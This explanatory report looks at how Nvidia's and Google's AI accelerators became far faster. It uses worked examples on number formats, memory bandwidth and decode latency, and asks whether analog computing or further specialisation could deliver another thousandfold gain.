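# Specialised AI chips and the prospect of another large speed-up, with analog computing as a candidate

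## What AI chips compute and how a speed-up is counted

An AI accelerator is a chip used mainly for the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind today's language models and image generators. Some accelerators descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and its rivals first sold for drawing video games. Others, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), were designed for neural networks from the start. Nvidia's chips became about a thousand times faster at this work in the decade to 2023, and nobody knows whether a similar speed-up can happen again. One candidate is analog computing, an old idea in which a physical quantity such as a voltage represents a number and the physics of the circuit performs the calculation. Mechanical analog machines once predicted tides and solved differential equations (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026, *Analog and hybrid computing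 in the 21st century*).

### The arithmetic of a layer

A neural network consists of layers, and a layer turns one list of numbers into another. It does so with a table of weights, the numbers that training has set. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, give it the inputs 4 and 5, and let the weights be these:

| | Weight on first input | Weight on second input |
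|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 3 |

The first output is 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13, and the second is 0 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 15. Mathematicians call the table a matrix and the list a vector, so this is a matrix-vector multiplication. A real layer has thousands of inputs and outputs. Some quick steps usually follow the multiplication, such as replacing negative results with zero, but the multiplication is most of the computation.

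A digital chip does the sum in steps called multiply-accumulates, or MACs. In each one, it multiplies one weight by one input and adds the product to a running total. By convention, each MAC counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the four weights in the example take four MACs, or eight operations. The chip loads each weight once for those two operations, as *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) points out.

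### Digital and analog values

A digital chip holds each number as a pattern of bits. Eight wires, each at a high or low voltage, can represent 256 different values. A slightly weak "high" still reads as high, so a little electrical noise doesn't change the value, and the chip can pass it through a million steps without drift. Adding bits increases precision but requires more circuitry. A multiplier for two 8-bit numbers needs hundreds of logic gates, and each gate uses energy when it switches.

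An analog circuit can represent an entire number on one wire as the size of a voltage, a current or a charge. For example, 0.13 volts could stand for 13. Currents that meet at a junction add up without an adding circuit, and multiplication can be almost as simple. Ulmann and colleagues say analog machines have smaller, simpler computing elements that all work at once, and use less energy for switching and moving data. Several of them work for anabrid, a company that makes analog computers, so these claims come from advocates of the technology.

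Analog circuits lack the noise immunity of digital ones. If a voltage drifts from 0.130 to 0.134, the number it represents changes, and nothing in the circuit marks the new value as wrong. In theory, a single voltage could carry infinitely many digits, which would let an analog computer solve problems that no digital computer can. Ulmann and colleagues attribute that power to an unphysical assumption of unlimited precision; it disappears once the computation has to withstand small disturbances.

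Noise of that kind would rule out analog circuits for bookkeeping, but neural networks tolerate imprecision better. Engineers already use coarse number formats for them (a format sets how many bits represent each value and how those bits are arranged). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes methods that store each weight in three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. The inputs to a layer are harder to round. In models with more than roughly 6.7 billion weights, a few inputs reach about a hundred times the typical size, and a coarse scale wide enough to include them leaves little resolution for the rest.

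### Training, prefill and decode

Training sets the network's weights. A computer runs examples through the network, compares the output with the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this many times. Inference means using the trained network. During training, the computer applies the same weights to a large batch of data at once and only the total time matters, whereas during inference someone is often waiting for the answer.

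Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and their inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it produces the reply one token at a time, and each new token depends on the one before. The system keeps a record of earlier tokens, called the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), and reads it for each new token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the entire text. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) liken prefill to training but argue that decode is so different that current GPUs and TPUs are inefficient at it.

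The cache can grow larger than the model's weights. Patel and Singh calculate that Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, has 13.4 gigabytes (GB) of weights in a 16-bit format and a 2.1 GB cache at about 4,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, which is more than that model can handle, the cache would take 68.7 GB. Later designs shrink the cache by sharing entries between parts of the model, but Llama 3 8B would still need 17.2 GB at the same length, slightly more than its weights.

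### Compute or memory: the time rule

To run a layer, a chip has to fetch numbers from memory and do arithmetic on them. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook that came out of Google DeepMind in 2025, gives the standard rule for how long this takes:

**running time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak rate) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)**

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the memory can deliver. The rule takes the larger term because a chip can usually fetch the next numbers while it multiplies the current ones. Without this overlap, the two times add, which at most doubles the estimated time. Engineers call a job compute-bound when the first term is larger and memory-bound when the second is.

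Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, has a peak rate of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Suppose it runs Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model whose weights take up 15.2 GB at two bytes each, which makes about 7.6 billion weights. To decode one token for one user, the chip uses every weight once, at two operations apiece:

- arithmetic: 15.2 billion operations ÷ 989 trillion per second = 0.015 milliseconds
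- memory: 15.2 billion bytes ÷ 3.35 trillion per second = 4.5 milliseconds

The memory term is some 300 times the other. For more than 99% of the time the arithmetic units have nothing to do. (The KV cache adds only about 0.1 GB at 2,000 tokens, so the sum leaves it out.)

Prefill, by contrast, is limited by arithmetic. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the chip still fetches the weights about once, in 4.5 milliseconds, but it does 2,000 times as much arithmetic, which takes 31 milliseconds. By the textbook's figures, the two times are equal when one load of the weights serves about 300 tokens on an H100, or 240 on Google's TPU v5e.

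A company that serves many users can push decode towards that point by producing tokens for all of them in one pass, but each user needs a separate cache. *All About Transformer Inference*, from How To Scale Your Model, works through the example of a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model on eight TPU v5e chips, with about 8,000 tokens of text per user. One user could at best get a token every 5 milliseconds, or 200 a second. With eight users, the total rises to 659 tokens a second, but each user waits 12 milliseconds per token. Serving 240 users would take about 1,630 GB of memory, and the eight chips have 128 GB. With a cache one-fifth the size, the same chips could produce 1,429 tokens a second in total for eight users.

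These times are minimums, and real systems exceed them by varying amounts. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed Qwen-2.5-7B for a single user on the H100 and on the L4, a cheaper Nvidia card with one eleventh of the bandwidth. The L4 took 62.3 milliseconds per token, against a minimum of 51. The H100 took 14.8, more than three times its minimum of 4.5, so it was only about four times as fast as the L4 despite having eleven times the bandwidth. Chen attributes this to the time the host computer spends launching each small piece of work on the GPU. To test this, Chen recorded the sequence of launches once and replayed it, which cut the H100's time to 11.8 milliseconds and barely changed the L4's. The explanation looks right but incomplete, because 11.8 milliseconds is still two and a half times the minimum.

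### Measures of speed, energy and cost

Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, caution against treating speed as one number. Chip makers most often advertise the peak rate, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS). For floating-point numbers, whose decimal point can move, they use TFLOPS, or PFLOPS for thousands of TFLOPS. A peak rate means little unless the number format is given, since a chip typically does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Chatbot users notice the time per token instead. The table applies the time rule to the Qwen example, first with the H100's figures and then with those of two imaginary successors.

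| | Prefill, 2,000 tokens | Decode, one token |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 31 ms | 4.5 ms |
| Ten times the peak rate | 4.5 ms | 4.5 ms |
| Ten times the memory bandwidth | 31 ms | 0.45 ms |

The chip in the second row is ten times better in TOPS, about seven times better at processing a prompt, and no better at generating the reply to a single user.

Nvidia now sells a chip that resembles the third row. The Groq 3 LPU keeps its data in SRAM, a fast memory on the chip itself. Nvidia gives its bandwidth as 150 trillion bytes per second, about 45 times the H100's. Its peak rate in an 8-bit format is 1,200 TOPS, according to StorageReview, compared with about 2,000 for the H100. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that racks of these chips were in full production, and it markets them for fast decoding.

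The drawback is that one chip holds only half a gigabyte, so the small Qwen model would need 31 of them just to store its 16-bit weights. By the figures ServeTheHome reported from the Hot Chips conference, a full rack of 256 chips has 128 GB, which is too little for the 140 GB of 16-bit weights in Llama 3 70B. SRAM also costs orders of magnitude more per bit than ordinary memory, as Xu and colleagues note, so the saved milliseconds are expensive.

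Energy efficiency is measured in TOPS per watt (TOPS/W). Since a watt is a joule per second, one TOPS/W is the same as one operation per picojoule, a trillionth of a joule. Here too, arithmetic can account for less of the total than moving data. Patel and Singh cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory, against a few picojoules for a floating-point operation. Those figures are for 45-nanometre chips, which are long out of date. Ma and Patterson give rough figures of 1,638 GB per second at 40 watts for a stack of HBM4, the high-bandwidth memory of the newest accelerators, which works out at about 195 picojoules for the same 64 bits. That is far less, though arithmetic now uses less energy as well. In single-user decode, those 64 bits hold four 16-bit weights, which are used in only eight operations. Cutting the energy used by arithmetic to a tenth might therefore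 barely reduce the total energy per token.

This makes a TOPS/W figure easy to misread on its own, especially when it covers only the part of the chip that multiplies. Xu and colleagues want such comparisons to specify the workload and count the power used by the whole platform, including memory.

Performance per dollar is a chip's peak rate divided by its price. It is a good measure for compute-bound work but a poor one for decode, where the buyer is mostly paying for memory. Ma and Patterson report that high-bandwidth memory became about 35% more expensive between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, while ordinary memory got cheaper over a similar period. They prefer to divide realistic performance by the total cost of owning the system, including power as well as the purchase price. That measure is better, but outsiders can seldom calculate it, so long-run comparisons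 mostly use peak rate and list price.

### The questions about another speed-up

A claim that AI chips will become a thousand times better is unclear without a specific measure, because different measures improve at different rates. Between 2012 and 2022, by Ma and Patterson's count, the peak rate of Nvidia's GPUs in 64-bit arithmetic, which is used for scientific work, rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. A thousandfold rise in peak rate could come with a much smaller improvement in the time or energy per token.

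Chip designers have spent years specialising their products for the multiply-accumulate. Would further specialisation still help, and is another thousandfold gain near on any of these measures? If digital designs cannot supply it, could analog circuits do so later? Analog circuits are appealing because many designs multiply inside the memory cells that hold the weights, so the weights don't have to move, and such a chip could in principle reduce both terms of the time rule at once. The pace matters too, because a sudden gain worth many years of progress at the old rate would upset forecasts far more than the same gain spread over a decade.

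## How Nvidia's chips became a thousand times faster in a decade

The thousandfold figure comes from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, who has shown updated versions of one chart in his talks for years. The chart plots the peak inference rate of a single GPU, beginning with the K20X of 2012, which Nvidia designed for graphics and scientific computing. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) reported a 1,000-fold gain from the K20X to the H100 over ten years. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) added the B200 and raised the gain to 5,000-fold over twelve years.

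| Chip | Year | Peak rate, TOPS | Format | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | 32-bit | |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.84 | 32-bit | |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 16-bit | Shorter format, dot-product instruction |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 16-bit | Matrix instruction |
| Q8000 | 2018 | 261 | 8-bit | 8-bit matrix instruction |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | 8-bit | Sparsity |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | 8-bit | 8-bit floating point |
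| B200 | 2024 | 20,000 | 4-bit | 4-bit floating point, two dies |

Dally also splits the gain into factors that multiply together:

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Larger instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Second die | | 2 |
| Product of the factors | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Ratio of the peak rates | 1,015 | 5,076 |

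### Shorter numbers

The K20X used 32-bit numbers for neural-network arithmetic because graphics needs that precision. Neural networks can work with fewer bits, so Nvidia halved the number three times, from 32 to 4.

Halving the number of bits in a multiplication saves more than half the work, because the circuit multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, as in long multiplication. Two 32-bit numbers produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 one-bit products, which the circuit then has to add up. Two 8-bit numbers produce 64, a sixteenth as many. Energy use falls by a similar factor. On a 45-nanometre chip, a 32-bit integer multiplication uses 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one uses 0.2, according to figures that Dally takes from the engineer Mark Horowitz. The energy for addition falls less, from 0.1 picojoules to 0.03.

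By the same reasoning, the step from 8 bits to 4 should have added another factor of 4, but Dally's total only doubles. In a Singapore lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) called the step "almost 4x" but still gave a total of 32. Doubling is closer to the hardware's actual speed-up. Tirumala and Wong (2024), who presented the B200's design for Nvidia, list 4,096 MACs per clock cycle at 16 bits for each of the chip's processing blocks, 8,192 at 8 bits and 16,384 at 4 bits. A likely reason is that the chip also has to carry the numbers to its multipliers, and that work shrinks only in proportion to the number of bits.

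Four bits can represent only 16 values, and Dally told an Nvidia conference that a model's accuracy "will drop precipitously" if its numbers are simply rounded to so few (The Next Platform, 2023). Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, limits the loss in two ways. One is to give each group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, so that groups of small weights get a finer scale than groups of large ones. The scale factors add half a bit per number, so NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number.

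The other remedy is clipping. Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 0.8. Sixteen evenly spaced values across that range are about 0.11 apart, which is coarse when most weights are close to zero. If the software treats every weight beyond ±0.2 as ±0.2, the spacing shrinks to about 0.03. A few large weights are then badly wrong, but the many small ones become more accurate. Dally says that with the best cut-off, four bits do nearly as well as six.

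The 4-bit format seems to work in practice. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*, leading open models now come in 4-bit versions that have nearly twice the throughput per chip of the 8-bit versions, with indistinguishable accuracy.

### Larger instructions

A GPU runs a program as a series of instructions. It has to fetch and decode each one, then collect the numbers to work on. Dally estimates that this takes about 30 picojoules on a 45-nanometre chip, however much arithmetic follows. The largest useful instruction on the K20X was a single multiply-accumulate. At 16 bits, the arithmetic takes 1.5 picojoules, so the chip used twenty times as much energy on preparation as on the calculation.

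Nvidia's solution was to put more arithmetic into each instruction. The P100 could multiply four pairs of numbers and add up the results in one go. The V100's instruction multiplies two blocks of 4 × 4 numbers and adds the result to a third block. Each of the 16 outputs is a sum of four products, so one instruction performs 64 MACs, or 128 operations. Dividing the total energy by the number of operations gives the last column here:

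| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic, pJ | Fixed cost, pJ | Total per operation, pJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-accumulate | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 15.8 |
| Four-element dot product | 8 | 6 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 4 × 4 matrix block | 128 | 110 | 30 | 1.1 |

The energy per operation falls about 14-fold, close to Dally's 12.5. Nearly all of the saving comes from the fixed overhead, because the arithmetic itself takes roughly the same energy per operation in every row.

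The overhead percentages on Dally's slides have different bases. The 2,000% for the single multiply-accumulate is relative to the arithmetic, while the 22% for the matrix block is a share of the total. Relative to the arithmetic, the matrix block's overhead is 27%, the figure Dally (2024) shows in another version of the table. The 8-bit matrix instruction of 2018 cut the overhead to 16% of the total, and Dally puts the overhead on current GPUs at about 11%.

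Nvidia's marketing staff disliked the name "matrix multiply-accumulate instruction" and sold the circuits as tensor cores. Tensor cores weakened the case for fully custom chips, whose main advantage had been avoiding instruction overhead. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), an article for Nvidia, quotes Dally's claim that GPUs with tensor cores can be as efficient as dedicated accelerators and still be programmable.

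### Manufacturing, sparsity and the second die

Between the K20X and the B200, Nvidia moved from a 28 nm process to a 4 nm one. Dally puts the resulting gain at threefold, judging by performance per watt. He says it should have been about sevenfold if the process names were measurements, but he calls the names "a little bit made up". The spacing of the metal wires on the chip shrank by slightly less than a factor of three.

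Performance per watt may understate what manufacturing contributed, because finer processes also fit more transistors on a chip, and tensor cores take up space. The K20X had 7.1 billion transistors, according to TechPowerUp, and the V100 had 21 billion five years later. Part of that increase came from a larger die (815 square millimetres instead of 561), a factor missing from Dally's list.

Sparsity means skipping the weights that hardly matter. Dally and a colleague showed in 2015 that engineers could delete most of a network's connections without losing accuracy. Dally then spent four or five years trying to turn this into faster hardware. The deleted weights become zeros in irregular places, and the circuitry that finds and skips them can use more energy than it saves. Dally (2022), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, judged that two of Nvidia's experimental chips for sparse networks brought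 only marginal gains at the level of a whole system.

The A100 avoids the problem by requiring a regular pattern in which at most two of every four weights are non-zero. If four neighbouring weights are 0.9, 0.05, −0.7 and 0.1, the developer sets the second and fourth to zero and retrains the network so that the others compensate. The chip stores 0.9 and −0.7 with their positions, uses the positions to pick the two matching inputs, and does two multiplications instead of four. The advertised rate doubles because it includes the two skipped multiplications.

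The last factor comes from the B200's use of two dies, each as large as the manufacturing equipment can print, joined by a fast link that makes them behave as one GPU. Dally admits that Nvidia "cheated a little bit" here and that the gain for a single die is 2,500-fold.

### How well the figure holds up

Dally labels the chart in 8-bit operations, but it begins with 32-bit results and ends with a 4-bit one. The gain is much smaller at a fixed precision. The B200 in Nvidia's standard eight-GPU server reaches 75 trillion 32-bit operations per second outside its tensor cores, according to Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on data-centre hardware. That is only 19 times the K20X's rate, although the B200 came twelve years later and has an extra die. At 16 bits, the same B200 reaches 2,250 trillion operations per second without sparsity, about 106 times the P100's rate of eight years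 earlier. The V100's tensor cores contributed a factor of six to that gain in a single year.

The 19-fold figure understates the progress, though, because Nvidia devoted its transistors to the formats that neural networks use. If a model works equally well in 4 bits, there is no reason to use 32, so the shorter format provides a real speed-up. Work that needs the extra precision, such as many scientific simulations, doesn't get that speed-up.

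The factor for sparsity is more questionable, because many models don't use the two-in-four pattern and the chip runs them at the lower "dense" rate. Without sparsity, the H100's gain over the K20X is about 500-fold and the B200's about 2,500-fold. Counting only one of the B200's dies reduces its gain further, to 1,270-fold.

Another part of the speed gain comes from higher power draw. Dally reports that speed rose 5,000-fold in twelve years and efficiency 1,250-fold, which implies that the newer chip draws four times as much power. The specifications roughly agree, since the K20X draws up to 235 watts and the server version of the B200 up to 1,000. Dividing peak speed by power gives an efficiency gain of about 1,070 times from the K20X to the B200, and 340 times from the K20X to the H100, which draws 700 watts. These lower numbers are more relevant to anyone who pays for electricity or has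 a fixed supply of it.

The efficiency figure also shows that the decomposition is approximate. Dally explains the gains from formats, instructions and manufacturing mainly as energy savings. If those three and sparsity were all exact energy savings, efficiency would have risen by 32 × 12.5 × 3 × 2 = 2,400, about twice what he reports. The Next Platform's account of an earlier Dally talk divides the first thousandfold differently, with 4 for precision, 100 for architecture and 2.5 for manufacturing. Both versions multiply to 1,000. The factor of 4 is the reduction in bits from 32 to 8, and Dally's 16 is the square of that. The order of importance is fairly safe (manufacturing contributed little), but the individual factors are rounded estimates of how much each change contributed.

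All of these are peak rates, which real programs don't reach. According to SemiAnalysis, the H100 hits its power limit before it reaches its nominal 2,000 TFLOPS. Even so, benchmarks suggest that real performance does improve from one chip to the next. Dally shows that in the best results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times training jobs, the H100 was 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been two and a half years earlier, while better software had made the A100 itself 2.5 times faster. Dividing 6.7 by 2.5 leaves a speed-up of about 2.7 times from the hardware, compared with a 3.2-fold rise in the 16-bit peak rate.

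The chart overstates the speed-up for a chatbot's replies, because memory bandwidth limits single-user decode. Bandwidth rose from 250 billion bytes per second on the K20X to 8 trillion on the B200, a factor of 32. Shorter number formats also help, since each weight takes 4.5 bits instead of 32. Together, the two changes let the B200 read about 230 times as many weights per second, a large improvement but less than a twentieth of the 5,000-fold increase.

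### Huang's law

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, claimed in 2018 that chip progress had entered a new regime. He said Nvidia's GPUs had become 25 times faster at simulating molecules in five years, compared with the tenfold increase expected from Moore's law. Strictly, Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles roughly every two years, rather than speed. According to The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the chip industry, *IEEE Spectrum* named the trend Huang's law and *The Wall Street Journal* spread the name in 2020.

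Nvidia's version of the law, as Merritt puts it in *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote*, is that GPUs double their AI performance every year. Dally's chart fits this closely, with ten doublings in ten years and slightly more than twelve in twelve, but only because the number format changes along the way. The Chip Letter contrasts the law with a finding by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the 16-bit performance of machine-learning chips grew by 32% a year between 2008 and 2025. At that rate, performance grows 16-fold in a decade.

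Joel Hruska of the technology site *ExtremeTech* argued in 2020 that there was no such law. He thought that the supposed law depended on Moore's law, that eight years of data were too few, and that manufacturers were making the easiest improvements first and would run out of them. Four more years of rapid gains have answered the second objection. The third is harder to dismiss, and *The Chip Letter* concedes it by proposing a weaker law, under which AI chips improve faster than Moore's law predicts but at a declining rate.

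### Which gains can happen again

Cutting instruction overhead further would save little energy. If the overhead makes up 11% of the energy used, removing all of it would improve efficiency by about 12%, far less than the factor of 12.5 already gained.

Smaller number formats can still provide some further speed-up, but not much. Halving 4 bits twice leaves a single bit, which can represent only two values. Scale factors also take up space, so a 2-bit format with the same scales would need 2.5 bits per number and cut memory traffic by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. Dally has become more optimistic about going below 4 bits. The Next Platform reported from one of his earlier talks that he didn't expect inference to go much below 4 bits, because accuracy suffers. In 2026 he said that "quite a bit less than four bits" was possible and that he couldn't discuss some of the methods because they would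 appear in upcoming GPUs.

Manufacturing can keep improving, but a threefold gain in twelve years is only about 10% a year. Sparsity could double the rate again if networks worked with one weight in four, and Dally also wants to skip zeros among the inputs. But sparsity helps less on Nvidia's recent B300, an updated B200. By Lockwood's figures, the B300 performs 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity and 20,000 trillion with it, a gain of a third instead of a doubling. Nvidia can keep adding dies, but each one requires more silicon and more power.

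Chips would become about 27 times faster under optimistic assumptions: number formats shrink to one bit, with speed doubling each time the bit width halves, instruction overhead disappears, manufacturing improvements triple speed again, and sparsity doubles it again. Another thousandfold speed-up would therefore have to come largely from something else.

Dally concedes that "some of the easy things have been mined" but sees "room for a bunch of doublings". One possible source is logarithmic numbers, which let a chip multiply by adding, as a slide rule does. Adding these numbers is harder because it requires converting them to ordinary numbers, but a chip can postpone most of the conversion until the end of a long sum. In his 4-bit example, the worst rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for floating point. He also expects savings from circuits that move data with less energy, but he doesn't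 list analog computing as a candidate.

Dally argues that much better efficiency is possible, citing a test chip that reached 95.6 TOPS/W in 4-bit arithmetic, about ten times his figure for the H100. The chip measured 0.153 square millimetres, a tiny fraction of the size of a GPU, and reached that efficiency at its lowest voltage with half of its inputs at zero. A full-size product would be less efficient because it would also have to feed data to thousands of such units from memory outside the chip.

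In 2024, Dally forecast another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. He expected a further factor of 10 to 100 from more efficient and more specialised models, which would reduce the arithmetic a task needs without making the chip faster.

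## Custom accelerators and the present rate of improvement

Nvidia cut its instruction overhead in stages, until one instruction covered 64 multiply-accumulates. Google went much further with its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which it began using in 2015. A single TPU instruction can start millions of multiply-accumulates, because the engineers built the chip around that one operation.

Google's Tensor Processing Unit project began in 2013, when the company worked out that it would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team designed, built and installed the chip in 15 months. The team aimed for ten times the cost-performance of a GPU. The chip did only inference, and Google kept buying GPUs for training.

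### The systolic array

Most of the TPU's arithmetic happens in a grid of 256 × 256 cells, each of which can do one 8-bit multiply-accumulate per clock cycle. Engineers call such a grid a systolic array because data moves through it in regular pulses. Each cell stores one weight and connects only to its neighbours.

A 2 × 2 array can compute the small layer from the first section, with inputs 4 and 5. The chip first loads the weights, one column per output, so the left column holds 2 above 1 and the right column holds 0 above 3. The inputs then enter from the left, with the 4 in the top row and the 5 in the bottom row one cycle later. In each cycle, a cell multiplies its weight by the input from its left and adds the sum from above. It then passes the new sum down and the input to the right.

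| Cycle | Top left (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 0) | Bottom right (weight 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 4 = 8 | | | |
| 2 | | 8 + 1 × 5 = 13 | 0 × 4 = 0 | |
| 3 | | | | 0 + 3 × 5 = 15 |

The first output, 13, leaves the bottom of the left column in cycle 2, and the second output, 15, leaves the right column in cycle 3. The top left cell is free from cycle 2 onward, so another list of inputs can follow immediately.

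The full array takes in 256 inputs per cycle, and each passes through 256 cells. One read from memory therefore serves 256 multiplications. This saves energy because, as Jouppi and colleagues explain, reading a large on-chip memory uses much more power than the arithmetic. The array also needs very little control. One 12-byte instruction sends a whole batch of input lists past the stored weights, which for a batch of 200 produces 13 million multiply-accumulates. Control circuits occupy just 2% of the chip.

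Nvidia's tensor cores have a similar structure, according to *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019), but their weights move through along with the inputs. A TPU can hold its weights in place and stream any number of inputs past them.

The array is inefficient on small batches. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults* (2018) gives a formula in which an array of N × N cells needs 2N + B cycles to process a batch of B input lists. A 256 × 256 array therefore takes 513 cycles for one list and 1,512 for a thousand, or about 1.5 per list.

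Fetching the weights takes even longer. The first TPU's memory delivered 34 billion bytes per second, so it needed about 1,350 cycles to supply the 65,536 weights that fill the array. The array uses those weights for only one cycle per input list, so with a batch of 200 lists it would be busy for about 200 of every 1,350 cycles, or 15% of the time. Google measured 12.7% on its most heavily used type of network.

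### Google's comparison of 2017

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with two chips from the same data centres, an Intel Haswell CPU (a general-purpose processor) and an Nvidia K80 GPU. They ran six neural networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work at the time. With each network weighted by how much Google used it, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as one of the K80's two dies.

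The TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as the K80 server when the calculation included the host computer that feeds the chip, and 25 to 29 times as much when it did not.

Specialisation explains only part of this lead. Some of it came from the number format, because the TPU used 8-bit integers and the K80 used floating-point numbers. Google also ran the K80 without its faster clock setting, which would have needed more power and cooling.

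Response-time limits also reduced the GPU's throughput. One application had to answer within 7 milliseconds, so the K80 could process only 16 requests at a time and reached 37% of its maximum throughput. The TPU met the same limit with batches of 200 and reached 80% of its own maximum.

These results are now out of date. Nvidia's V100, which has tensor cores, came out in the same year as the paper and had a higher peak rate with 16-bit numbers than the TPU had with 8-bit ones, though its die was more than twice as large.

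The paper's findings about memory have held up better. Memory bandwidth limited four of the six networks. In the team's simulations, a faster clock gave almost no benefit on average, and a larger array of 512 × 512 cells made the chip slightly slower. Giving the chip the K80's type of memory would have roughly tripled its speed.

### Products and roadmaps in late 2026

Chip designers now specialise further by building separate chips for training and inference, or for decode alone. The table lists the main products and plans. Google's figures come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), and Amazon's come from its announcement *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) and Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026). The AMD entries come from a company press release (2026). Most of the claimed gains are upper limits, and this report cites no independent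 tests of the manufacturers' claims. The two Nvidia gains are calculated from specifications.

| Chip | Status | Main use | Gain | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t | Announced April 2026 | Training | 2.7× per dollar, 2× per watt | Ironwood, the previous TPU |
| Google TPU 8i | Announced April 2026 | Inference | 1.8× per dollar, 2× per watt | Ironwood |
| Google TPU 8i Max | Announced November 2026 | Inference on long texts | 2× compute and memory | TPU 8i |
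| Amazon Trainium3 | On sale since December 2025 | Training and inference | 4.4× compute, 4× energy efficiency | Trainium2, per server |
| Amazon Trainium3SR | Limited preview | Decode | 5.5× tokens per second | Trainium3 alone |
| Amazon Trainium4 | Due in second half of 2027 | Training and inference | 10× 4-bit compute, 5× memory bandwidth | Trainium3 |
| AMD MI455X | Shown January 2026 | Training and inference | None stated; 3 exaflops per rack | |
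| AMD MI500 | Due in 2027 | Training and inference | 1,000× | MI300X "platform" |
| Nvidia Rubin | Shipping | Training and inference | 3.3× 4-bit rate | B300 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | In production | Decode | 45× memory bandwidth per chip | H100 |

Microsoft and Meta also design accelerators, called Maia and MTIA respectively. Meta has recently become a TPU customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*.

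Google's two main chips balance arithmetic and memory differently. The 8t has the higher peak rate, at 12.6 PFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic against 10.1 for the 8i. The 8i has more memory bandwidth, at 8.6 trillion bytes per second against 6.5 trillion, and three times as much on-chip memory. Relative to its peak arithmetic rate, the 8i therefore has about 1.6 times the bandwidth of the 8t. Google's explanation is that inference needs more memory per unit of compute, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

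Google also changed the network between the chips. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, often on different chips. In the older layout, with 1,024 chips, a message from one chip to another might need 16 hops, compared with at most seven in the 8i's network.

In Google's launch post, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat says the larger on-chip memory keeps a model's active data entirely on the chip. That can't be true of long conversations on a single chip, because the 8i's 384 megabytes of on-chip memory would hold about 3,000 tokens of Llama 3 8B's KV cache. Larger groups of chips can pool their memory, but they usually run larger models for many users.

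Much of the TPU 8t's gain over Ironwood comes from shorter number formats. A full group of 9,600 8t chips reaches 121 exaflops, compared with 42.5 for 9,216 Ironwood chips, according to TechRadar's *Google Cloud presenta la octava generación de TPU* (2026). That is 2.7 times as much per chip. The 8t has native 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks and which, according to Gupta and Mugazambi, doubles the rate of the 8t's matrix units. At equal precision, an 8t chip would be only about 1.4 times as fast as an Ironwood chip.

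TechRadar reports that a full group of inference chips went from 1.2 to 11.6 exaflops, almost a tenfold rise, but the group also grew from 256 to 1,152 chips. Each chip is therefore only 2.2 times as fast, again partly because of the shorter format. The 8i Max doubles performance by putting two 8i chips in one package. Tom's Hardware still listed all four of Google's new systems as "coming soon" in November.

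Amazon's 4.4-fold gain also compares servers of different sizes. The Trainium3 server has 144 chips. Amazon's *AWS Trainium2 instances now generally available* (2024) describes the older one as four linked servers, which at 16 chips each makes 64. Each new chip is then about 1.9 times as fast as an old one. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* counts 48 older chips, which would reduce the gain to 1.5. The claimed fourfold gain in energy efficiency is hard to reconcile with these figures. If it applied to peak arithmetic, the new server would draw only 10% more power than the old one despite having over twice as many chips, so Amazon probably measured it on some other workload.

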